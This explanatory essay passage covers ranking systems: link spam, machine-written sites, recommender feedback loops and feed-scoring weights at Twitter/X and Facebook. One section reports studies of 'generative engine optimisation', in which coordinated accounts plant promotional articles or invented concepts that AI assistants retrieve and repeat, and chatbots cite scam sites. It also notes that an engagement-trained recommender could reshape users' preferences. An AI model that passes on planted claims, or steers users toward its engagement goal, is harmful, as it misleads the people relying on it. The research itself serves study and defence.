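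Google decided against using sentiment analysis, in which software judges whether a text is positive or negative, to treat hostile links as votes against a page. Singhal said this would not have caught DecorMyEyes, because most of the links from complaint sites didn't count and the Bloomberg article used neutral language. He said it would also have made it harder for users to find pages they need about elected officials and controversial ideas, because people write angrily about these subjects. Google also decided against blocking only DecorMyEyes, because that would have left the general problem in place. Within days it introduced a change that detected DecorMyEyes and hundreds of other merchants that, in its opinion, gave customers an extremely poor experience. It kept the method secret to make it harder to evade.

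Sullivan answered the second reason well by pointing out that Google's shopping search already collected customer ratings of merchants, including 343 reviews of this one, so Google didn't need to judge the mood of every page on the web. A shop's ratings are a much narrower signal than the tone of everything written about it. But Sullivan accepted that using ratings would encourage merchants to write fake reviews to promote themselves or hurt a rival.

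### Mass-produced pages

A link farm needs many pages, and language models can now fill them cheaply with readable text. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) ran a detector on 15 pages from each of thousands of English-language sites and counted a site as machine-written if most of its text was machine-written. Among sites of known authorship, they mislabelled only about 0.12% of the human-written ones. By this measure, 20.9% of the sites that the public web archive Common Crawl collected between January and July 2026 were machine-written. The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed all 67 test sites they made in September 2026 with an updated commercial website builder.

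They also ran 10,000 how-to searches on Microsoft's Bing in 2025. In 43.8% of them, at least one of the top ten results came from a machine-written site. These sites ranked almost as well as the others, with a median position of 12 against 11.

Some of the sites were modern link farms. He and Govindan found 32 identical-looking sites of generic articles on subjects such as jewellery and science. The sites carried no advertisements, but all of them linked to members of SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to rise in search results. Other operators had taken over abandoned addresses, which are useful because older links may still point to them. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted articles about everything from weather to tattoos.

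Machine-written text is not necessarily spam. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026, including pages by people who only wanted help with their prose. The share was 27.5% among websites in the lowest PageRank tier and 11.6% among those in the highest. Links therefore still separate AI text from human text to some extent, but these figures don't measure which pages are accurate or useful.

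Google's current spam policies prohibit most of the techniques described above. They ban buying links for ranking purposes, unless the site marks them "nofollow" or "sponsored", and excessive link exchanges ("Link to me and I'll link to you"). They also ban reusing expired addresses mainly to manipulate rankings, for example by putting casino content on a former elementary school's site.

Google prohibits "scaled content abuse" under a rule that *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) dates to 2024. The rule covers sites that generate many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users, whether people or machines write them. Google therefore doesn't have to rely on detecting AI text, which is unreliable, but it does have to infer the publisher's purpose. In August 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) described reports that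 Google's latest update was aimed at mass-generated AI pages.

### Influencing AI-written answers

Many people now read an answer instead of a list of links. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Smith (2026) found that Google placed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results for 51.5% of representative queries. To produce such an answer, a system retrieves web pages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer and usually cites some of the pages. Someone trying to manipulate the answer therefore no longer needs a page that ranks high or has human readers, as long as the system retrieves it.

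Companies that sell this kind of influence call it generative engine optimisation. Some of it is harmless, such as writing more clearly, but helpful rewriting and manipulation both work by changing the text that the system reads, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies. On 15 May 2026, Google published a guide to permitted optimisation and clarified that its spam policies also cover AI answers. The clarification added no new rules (PPC Land, 2026).

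The most detailed evidence on this trade comes from China. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid a vendor to promote a company that did not exist, and found that two accounts published the articles. They searched for other clients these accounts had promoted, found more accounts promoting those clients, and repeated the process. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles. Few people followed these accounts; on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account had nine followers. The share of articles there that ranked or recommended products rose from 16% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese AI assistants began searching the web.

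Tang and colleagues then put ten shopping questions to nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Wenxin, which is made by the Chinese search company Baidu. For the nine questions about product categories, accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages that the assistants cited. Counting every page that named the client raises the figure to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. Wenxin cited the network most, largely through Baidu's own publishing platform.

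In a second set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for leading brands. Some clients were also known independently of the articles, so this doesn't prove that the articles worked. Clients that published more articles were no more likely to be named, so buying more articles may achieve little. The clearest sign of influence involves a bicycle brand that 188 accounts had promoted, often as the "king" in a supposedly traditional ranking of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

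Other tests also had mixed results. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who invented a concept and posted about it on websites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but attempts on other topics mostly failed. An invented term is probably an easy target because no other pages contradict the planted ones. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots were better than search engines at not repeating falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

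Companies that put themselves first in their own "best of" lists may be helping their competitors. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that 83% of AI answers using such lists left out the brand that published the list.

Shoppers can lose money when an AI assistant relies on a bad site. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about roughly 151 brands. Risky sites, such as ones impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers with a risky site included a warning to avoid it.

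Checking an answer against its sources would not catch a planted claim, because the sources contain it. Tang and colleagues recommend looking at who published the sources, and treating articles from coordinated accounts as one source. The same reasoning applies to link farms, where a hundred links from one owner are not independent opinions.

*John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google's John Mueller told an interviewer the company's systems would eventually catch up with such tactics. The tactics can also change quickly. In March 2026, a national television programme in China exposed the use of ranked lists to influence AI assistants. Ranked-list titles fell from 50% of the network's promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Tang and colleagues could not tell whether the accounts were evading detection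 or their clients wanted something different. The bicycle brand's campaign kept publishing rankings until early September, when 71 of 80 new articles took other forms. Most of these posed as corrections, warning readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading before presenting the brand's "real" standing.

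## How a ranking shapes the data it learns from

A ranking can go wrong even if no website owner tries to manipulate it, because it influences the clicks it learns from. Suppose a music site lists its highest-scoring songs. Users can click only on what they see, and they look mostly near the top of the list. Engineers then train the next version of the ranking model on those clicks, so it tends to favour the songs the last version displayed. Unlike a retry storm, this feedback loop can run for years without anything appearing to break.

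When a song has no clicks, the data doesn't show whether users disliked it or never saw it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this exposure bias. Collecting more clicks doesn't help if they all come from the same ranking. Engineers can adjust for a song's position if they know how often people look at each place in the list, but no adjustment can recover clicks on a song that the system never showed.

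### Two equally good songs

The simplest model of this loop is the Pólya urn. Two equally good songs, A and B, start with one click each. Each new user clicks on one of them, with a probability equal to that song's share of the clicks so far.

The first user chooses A with probability 1/2. If that happens, A has two of the three clicks, so the second user chooses it with probability 2/3. The chance that both users choose A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both choose B is also 1/3, so the chance that they choose differently is 1/3. If the users had ignored earlier clicks, these chances would have been 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

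The same pattern holds for any number of users. Take a particular order of *n* new clicks in which A gets *k* and B gets the rest. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual clicks gives

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

whatever the order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that A gets exactly *k* new clicks is 1/(n + 1). Every result from 0 to *n* is equally likely. In the long run, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It has a 10% chance of ending above 90% and a 10% chance of ending below 10%. There is therefore a 20% chance that one of two equally good songs ends up with more than 90% of the clicks. If 1,000 users had chosen by tossing coins, A's share would almost certainly have been close to half.

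Luck matters most in the first few clicks. If each song starts with ten clicks instead of one, the chance that either ends with more than 90% of the clicks falls from 20% to about 8 in a million. This suggests a site could reduce the role of luck by showing new items to some users at random before ranking them. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* makes a similar case for partly random ranking in search engines.

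The urn model leaves out differences in quality and taste, and the other ways people hear about songs. It also fixes the strength of the feedback. More generally, the chance of a click could be proportional to a song's past clicks raised to some power γ, which is 1 in the urn model. If γ is greater than 1, one song eventually gets every new click. If γ is less than 1, the shares of two equally good songs drift back towards half. In a real ranking, γ could be above or below 1.

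### Eight runs of the same music market

It is hard to tell how much of a hit's success was luck, because nobody can replay history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download any of 48 songs by unknown bands.

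The researchers ran two experiments with about 7,000 people each. In each one, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 people, who could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero.

In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order, so download counts could influence their choices but not the order of the songs. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, so earlier users' downloads determined the order, as in a simple ranking system.

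In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. Better songs still did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, writes that quality poorly predicted popularity, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

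Random assignment makes the comparisons within each experiment convincing, but the comparison between the two experiments is weaker because the participants changed along with the layout. According to the supplement by Salganik and colleagues, 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second. The market was also much smaller than a real one, and the median participant listened to only one song. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and reviews.

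A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the effect of false counts by inverting the songs' popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. 12,207 participants could then listen to the songs and download them. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this was not true of the market as a whole. People's response to the information made it more accurate, which is the opposite of the self-defeating prediction on Merton's list.

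### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

If people find pages through a search engine and then link to them, an engine that ranks pages by links could keep popular pages on top. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart. The 20% of pages with the most incoming links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% gained almost none. But popular pages would also gain most of the new links if people found pages only by following existing links, so Cho and Roy used a model to estimate the effect of search.

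In their model, a page's popularity *P* is the fraction of web users who like it, and its quality *Q* is the probability that a new visitor will like it. Popularity grows at the rate

dP/dt = c × P^γ × (Q − P),

where *c* is a constant. The term P^γ represents visits, and Q − P represents the people who would like the page but have not yet found it. For users who follow random links, γ = 1. For users who rely on search, Cho and Roy combined two measurements. Clicks fell with a page's rank *r* in proportion to r^(−3/2), and rank was itself proportional to P^(−3/2). Visits are then proportional to P^(9/4), so γ = 2.25. A page that 90% of users like gets 140 times as many visits as one that 10% like, instead of nine times as many.

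Cho and Roy modeled the rise of an excellent new page that only one user in 100 million liked at first. The page became popular after about 25 units of time when people followed links at random, and after 1,650, or 66 times as long, when they relied on search. Almost all of the delay came at the beginning, when the page got about 2,000 times fewer visits under search. Once enough people had found it, it became popular almost at once.

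*Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, 2006) compared this prediction with data on 28,164 websites, using link counts from Yahoo and traffic from Alexa, a service that tracked people who had installed its browser toolbar. If search worked as in Cho and Roy's model, traffic should have risen much faster than the number of links, with an exponent between 1.8 and 2.25. The measured exponent was about 0.8 over the part of the range that fitted a simple power law. A site there with ten times as many links therefore had about six times the traffic, compared with ten times under random surfing and at least 63 times under the search model.

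The two papers disagree mainly because Cho and Roy assumed that everybody sees the same list. They acknowledged that this was unrealistic for search in general, but thought it could describe the results for one query, such as "XML". Fortunato and colleagues pointed out that people search for many different things, and that most queries match only a small part of the web. A page about repairing accordions may rank millionth overall and still come first for the few people who want it. When Fortunato and colleagues added a realistic range of queries to the model, its predictions matched the traffic data closely, even with PageRank as the only ranking factor.

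Both papers could therefore be right about different pages. A new page on a narrow subject may find readers quickly, while a new guide to XML still has to compete with established ones for the same few places. The traffic data are good evidence against a general 66-fold delay, but they don't prove that search engines made traffic more equal. They include visits that did not come from search, and because they are a snapshot, they can't show how long new pages waited for their first readers. The researchers also compared traffic to whole sites with links to each site's main page, because Alexa reported traffic only for whole sites, as *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, explains.

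### The diversity paradox

Recommender systems give each user a different list. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, describe a "diversity paradox" in which these systems make each person's choices more varied but the population's choices less varied.

A recommender can broaden what each person listens to while concentrating the population's listening on one artist. Suppose 100 people each listen to one favourite artist, and no two share a favourite. A recommender then persuades all of them to spend half their time on the same new star. Each person now hears two artists instead of one, but the new star has gone from nothing to half of all listening, and each of the other artists has lost half of their audience time.

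Field studies disagree about whether recommendation engines broaden each person's choices while narrowing those of users as a whole. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that some studies found this pattern, while others, including studies of Spotify, found that individuals' choices narrowed too. Barlacchi and colleagues suspected that the studies disagreed partly because they compared different things, and built a simulation to test this.

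The researchers started with real records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music service Last.fm, and simulated two years of further choices under eight recommender systems, each retrained every month on the choices so far. They also varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a user picks from the 20 recommended items rather than choosing independently. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when it is concentrated on a few.

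At the end of the two years, users with higher adoption rates generally spread their consumption more evenly. The effect was large on Last.fm and small on Amazon. But total demand on Amazon became more concentrated. Under one system, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Total demand on Last.fm changed much less, so the simulation reproduced the paradox fairly well for Amazon but not for music.

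Barlacchi and colleagues then held the adoption rate fixed and followed users from month to month. Individual variety fell over time in both datasets, under every system and at every adoption rate. They concluded that the apparent gain in individual variety was "illusory".

That conclusion seems too strong. Comparing users at the same date is the right way to estimate what recommendations add, and in that comparison heavier use of recommendations was still associated with more variety. The decline over time was similar at every adoption rate, so recommendations may not have caused it. When the simulated users chose independently, they also drew heavily on items they had chosen before, which could narrow their consumption even without a recommender. The revision does show that a measurement at one date can hide a downward trend.

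The Gini coefficient can also be misleading, because it measures how evenly people divide their attention among the items they consume and can improve without anyone trying something new. This happened with SpectralCF on Last.fm, where users mostly redistributed their listening among artists they already knew.

### Users and creators inside the loop

De Pasquale and colleagues describe all of this in the language of control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems that change over time. They write a user's part of the loop as

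x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t)) and y(t) = g(x(t), r(t)),

where *x* is the user's internal state, such as their interests, *r* is what the system recommends, and *y* is what the user does. The system observes only *y*, but its recommendations can change *x*. Engineers usually train recommender systems to predict *y*, without planning for their effect on *x*. A thermostat is a familiar control system that corrects deviations by cooling a room that is too warm. The loops in a recommender system often make deviations larger.

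One such loop changes who uses the service. In an example by De Pasquale and colleagues, a platform has 495 users from one group and 505 from another. In each round, users in the first group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and users in the second have a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and new users replace them in proportion to each group's current share. After one round, the first group has shrunk to about 470, and it keeps shrinking, so the platform has less and less data about these people.

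Another feedback loop changes which creators are available to recommend. Suppose a platform has 210 users, and ten of them love a niche creator whose work interests the others less. If the system always shows each user the best option available at the time, this creator gets less than 5% of the audience. If creators tend to quit when their share is below 10%, the niche creator will probably leave. The best option for those ten users then drops in value from 0.9 to 0.2 on the paper's scale.

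If a platform guarantees every creator a minimum audience, it has to promote even a creator whose work nobody likes. De Pasquale and colleagues get better results by tying the guarantee to how much users would value each creator's work. They acknowledge that this isn't always best, because a creator with little appeal may be the only source of a particular viewpoint, or may improve with support.

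### Do recommendations change what people want?

A more worrying claim is that recommender systems change users' preferences, so that people come to want what the system shows them. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with a user whose interest in a topic, *x*, lies between 0 and 1. After each recommendation *r*, it becomes

x(t+1) = (1 − α) × x(t) + α × r(t),

where α is the strength of the recommendation's influence. The system recommends content at 1 to users above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else.

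If α = 0.1, each recommendation moves a user a tenth of the remaining distance toward its own value. Two users who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach about 0.95 and 0.05 after 20 recommendations, even though the system only matched content to their existing interests. De Pasquale and colleagues show that mixing in random content weakens this effect but also reduces engagement. They also note that people sometimes engage with content because it offends them, which the model leaves out.

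A system trained only to get the next click could change its users as a side effect. For one trained to increase engagement over months, changing users might help meet that goal, because people with stronger and more predictable interests could be easier to keep engaged. Training for long-term engagement usually involves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the longer-term results of its actions. De Pasquale and colleagues describe its use in recommender systems as still largely experimental.

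The model assumes that preferences shift, so it doesn't provide evidence that they do. If α were zero, nobody's preferences would change. The simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues has a similar limit, since it updates its users' tastes from their past choices by a fixed rule. Lerman lists "preference drift" among the effects of feedback loops, but her paper is theoretical and reports no new measurements.

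Clicks alone can't show whether a recommender has changed a user's taste. If a user clicks on more cookery videos this year than last, she may like cookery more than she did. The system may instead have discovered an interest she already had, or stopped showing her anything else. The music-market experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it showed that other people's choices affected what participants downloaded but not that their taste in music changed. Lerman argues that researchers should therefore ask people about their considered preferences as well as recording their behaviour.

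A convincing test would randomly assign people to different recommendations for several months, then offer everyone the same unpersonalised choice. If the groups still chose differently, that would be good evidence that the recommendations had changed what they wanted. Kertész and colleagues likewise recommend long-term studies on platforms, with access for outside researchers. Field experiments on political feeds come closest to this, though they mostly measure political attitudes over short periods. There is good evidence that rankings change what people choose, but much weaker evidence that they change underlying preferences.

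## How feeds score posts: Facebook's 2018 formula and its side effects

A feed can score posts using much more than clicks. Users also like, share, comment on and report posts, and designers have to decide how much each action counts. Their decisions affect which posts people see, and therefore which kinds of posts benefit the publishers and politicians who write them.

### A weighted sum of predictions

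When a user opens an algorithmic feed, the system gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely this user is to like each one, reply to it, share it and so on. It then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ w(a) × P(a),

where the sum covers every action *a*, P(a) is the predicted probability of that action, and w(a) is its weight. The system learns the probabilities from records of past behaviour, but people choose the weights.

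Twitter, which became X later that year, published its weights in spring 2023. No major platform had done this before, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Social Media Today lists a further weight of 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engages with.

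Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photograph of a sunset and a 1% chance of replying to it. The photograph's score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a provocative opinion and a 5% chance of replying to it, so the opinion scores 0.70, about three times as much. If there is also a 1% chance that the author will engage with the reply, the score rises to 1.45.

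The published code showed only part of how Twitter scored tweets. Twitter kept the weights in a separate file because it changed them often, and it updated them soon after the release. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets in the first version. Twitter also couldn't release the trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could see how much a reply counted but not which tweets the models predicted would get replies.

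The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience. A higher score moves a tweet up the feed, but its reach also depends on how users respond and how the system reacts to those responses.

X has since replaced the models but kept the weighted sum. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes such a sum in the company's 2025 code. According to X (2026), the May 2026 version uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict 15 kinds of response to each post based on the user's past actions. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. X says it has removed every "hand-engineered" feature, meaning the signals that engineers used to design for the model.

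X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Social Media Today reported that a like was still worth 0.5 and a repost 1, but a reply had fallen to about 5. Copying a post's link was worth about 20, and reporting a post −234.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predictions about one user, not counts of what other users have done, so some people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. A 0.1% chance that a user will report a post takes 0.234 off its score in that user's feed, which cancels out a 47% chance of a like. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would have almost no effect.

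X's 2026 code also gives very little weight to predicted viewing time. By JOPR's calculation, 125 seconds of it count as much as a like that is certain to happen. Narayanan had been glad not to find this signal in the 2023 code, because he thought that rewarding posts for making people pause would promote trashy content that they stare at but would never choose to share.

X is still adjusting the weights. In early December 2026, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reported that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and that the penalty for a "not interested" response had grown from 43.2 in August to 55.72. X had also begun to label posts that fish for replies. X said such posts get no points for predicted replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that this rule was already in force.

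### Why Facebook adopted MSI

In January 2018, Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021.

Facebook publicly explained the change in terms of well-being. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with friends and family, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz report that the documents also show a business reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Staff never worked out exactly why the numbers had fallen,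 but they thought professional video was probably part of the problem.

In theory, the two reasons were compatible. As an employee put it in a training video, people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many didn't much value having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the person resharing and that person's friends.

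Facebook also drew on experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments. The results helped staff predict how many more original posts people would write after getting each kind of response. The weights therefore partly reflected what encouraged people to post more, which was Facebook's goal. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document didn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments. A comment could encourage its recipient to post again, or it could start an argument that other people didn't enjoy reading.

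### The points, and a worked example

In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", and a reshare without added text were each worth 5. A reply to an event invitation was worth 15, although Hagey and Horwitz give different values for these replies. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number that depended on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

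A comment, message or share was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or share also qualified if it had a photo or video. Both "What a beautiful baby girl" and "You are a complete idiot" meet this standard. A significant comment counted 30 times as much as a like, while Twitter's updated 2023 weights counted a reply 27 times as much.

Suppose a family photo gets many likes and a few long comments from friends, while a political quarrel gets fewer likes but many long comments. If the formula neither discounts nor boosts interactions between friends, the posts score as follows.

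| | Family photo | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 × 1 = 200 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| Long comments | 5 × 30 = 150 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |
| Total | 350 | 1,390 |
| Total if the quarrel is between strangers | 350 | 1,390 × 0.3 = 417 |

The quarrel scores almost four times as much as the photo among friends, and still outscores it among strangers. Even after the discount, a stranger's long comment is worth 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends. None of the reported point values was negative, so a comment that condemned a post added as much to its score as one that praised it.

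The metric assigned these points to interactions after they happened, but Facebook had to rank posts beforehand, so it used predictions of those interactions. A 2% chance that a user will write a long comment on a friend's post adds an expected 0.6 points, more than the 0.5 points from a 50% chance of a like. A post could therefore rank well by provoking long comments from a few people in every hundred.

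Facebook also tried to predict what would happen after a user shared a post. A part of the formula called "downstream MSI" raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of resharing a post, and each reshare leads on average to 20 long comments between strangers, worth 9 points each. The expected downstream value is 0.02 × 20 × 9 = 3.6 points, more than that user could add by liking the post. The feed might then show someone a post mainly because it could start an argument among people that person had never met.

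### The benefits Facebook measured

MSI achieved much of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 found it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one internal memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful.

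In November 2019, a research note described MSI as "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including social interactions, daily users and revenue. According to Metz, the note also listed an increase in the time users spent on their News Feeds, but Hagey and Horwitz report that total time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both could be true if people spent more time on their feeds and less elsewhere on Facebook, such as watching videos.

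But most of these figures measure activity, so they can show that people commented more but not whether the comments did them any good. When Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought the quality of their feeds had declined.

### What Facebook expected, and what it learned

Facebook foresaw some of the side effects. It warned publishers that they would probably lose traffic, and many did. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed and 46% at Breitbart compared with the previous six months. These losses were a direct result of showing more posts from friends, and Facebook accepted them.

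At least one employee also saw a risk in the points for reactions. In 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The employee asked, "to play devil's advocate", whether this would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (Nieman Lab, 2021). The employee could ask this without any special data, because people often use an angry face for something they object to.

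The documents reported so far don't show anyone at Facebook predicting that political parties would rewrite their messages to suit the formula. Facebook ran three tests on a subset of users before the launch, but publishers and parties had little reason to change their posts for a feed most people weren't using yet. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

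In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to a senior Facebook official that the feed was rewarding divisive material. His example was BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued about race. Peretti said his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while their videos about the news and articles about animals did poorly.

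Peretti had an obvious interest in the matter because BuzzFeed had lost traffic, but Facebook's own research gave him some support. A memo that November reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts containing them had more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't establish that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could attract both, and the pattern might have existed before MSI. It does show that publishers could profit from making people angry, and the memo predicted that some would do so.

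Political parties said the new ranking encouraged them to post more negative content. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social-media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but added that "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

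The parties' complaints are fairly persuasive, although a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its own negative campaigning and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. The complaints came from several countries, and the parties were admitting to something unflattering. They also fit the formula, which scored arguments much higher than quiet approval. Like website owners with PageRank, the parties learned which posts ranked well and produced more of them. A party that stopped would have lost reach to its rivals, which helps explain why some continued despite worrying about the long-term effects on democracy.

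Other evidence from this period is weaker. The share of insults and threats on Spanish public pages about social and political issues rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before MSI, and the clashes themselves may have contributed to the rise. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) cites data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that "angry" was the top reaction to political content in early 2019 and that engagement was 50% higher than in 2018. Nieman Lab acknowledged that divisive stories might have risen regardless of the ranking.

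Facebook's researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists also confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", some of which had been growing for decades. He was right, but the researchers had made a narrower claim about which posts the ranking amplified.

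Facebook may well not have foreseen some of the side effects in January 2018, but by spring 2019 its researchers had documented them and traced them to particular parts of the formula. The researchers knew about the harm that continued after that, even if the company's leaders had not yet considered it.

### The repairs

Facebook responded fastest when MSI reduced use of the product, and took longer to make repairs aimed at harmful content. In April 2018, it found that the metric was reducing the number of daily users of its Android app in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video, according to Metz.

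In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which are reshared posts seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Staff later focused on downstream MSI, the boost for posts predicted to be reshared through long chains of users. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. It was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

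Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea but doubted Facebook could apply it broadly. She reported his condition as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

That condition was hard to meet because Facebook had designed the ranking to increase MSI, so removing one of its parts would probably reduce MSI even if users were better off. The word "material" allowed a small loss. But Facebook was now using the same proxy both to rank posts and to judge proposals for correcting the ranking, and the problem described by Goodhart's law is worst in that situation. MSI could fall because friends were talking less or because strangers were arguing less, and the total would not show which.

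Facebook also changed the points for reactions. All reactions had the same weight until at least December 2019, although their meanings varied by place. That month, an employee noted that people in Myanmar took "haha" as an insult on posts that weren't funny. Facebook later cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it announced internally that the value would fall to zero around 1 October. The same update was meant to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

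In the July 2020 proposal for this change, Facebook staff had considered both zero and 0.5 points. They consulted the communications department about which would be "more externally defendable", so the final number depended partly on how it would look in public.

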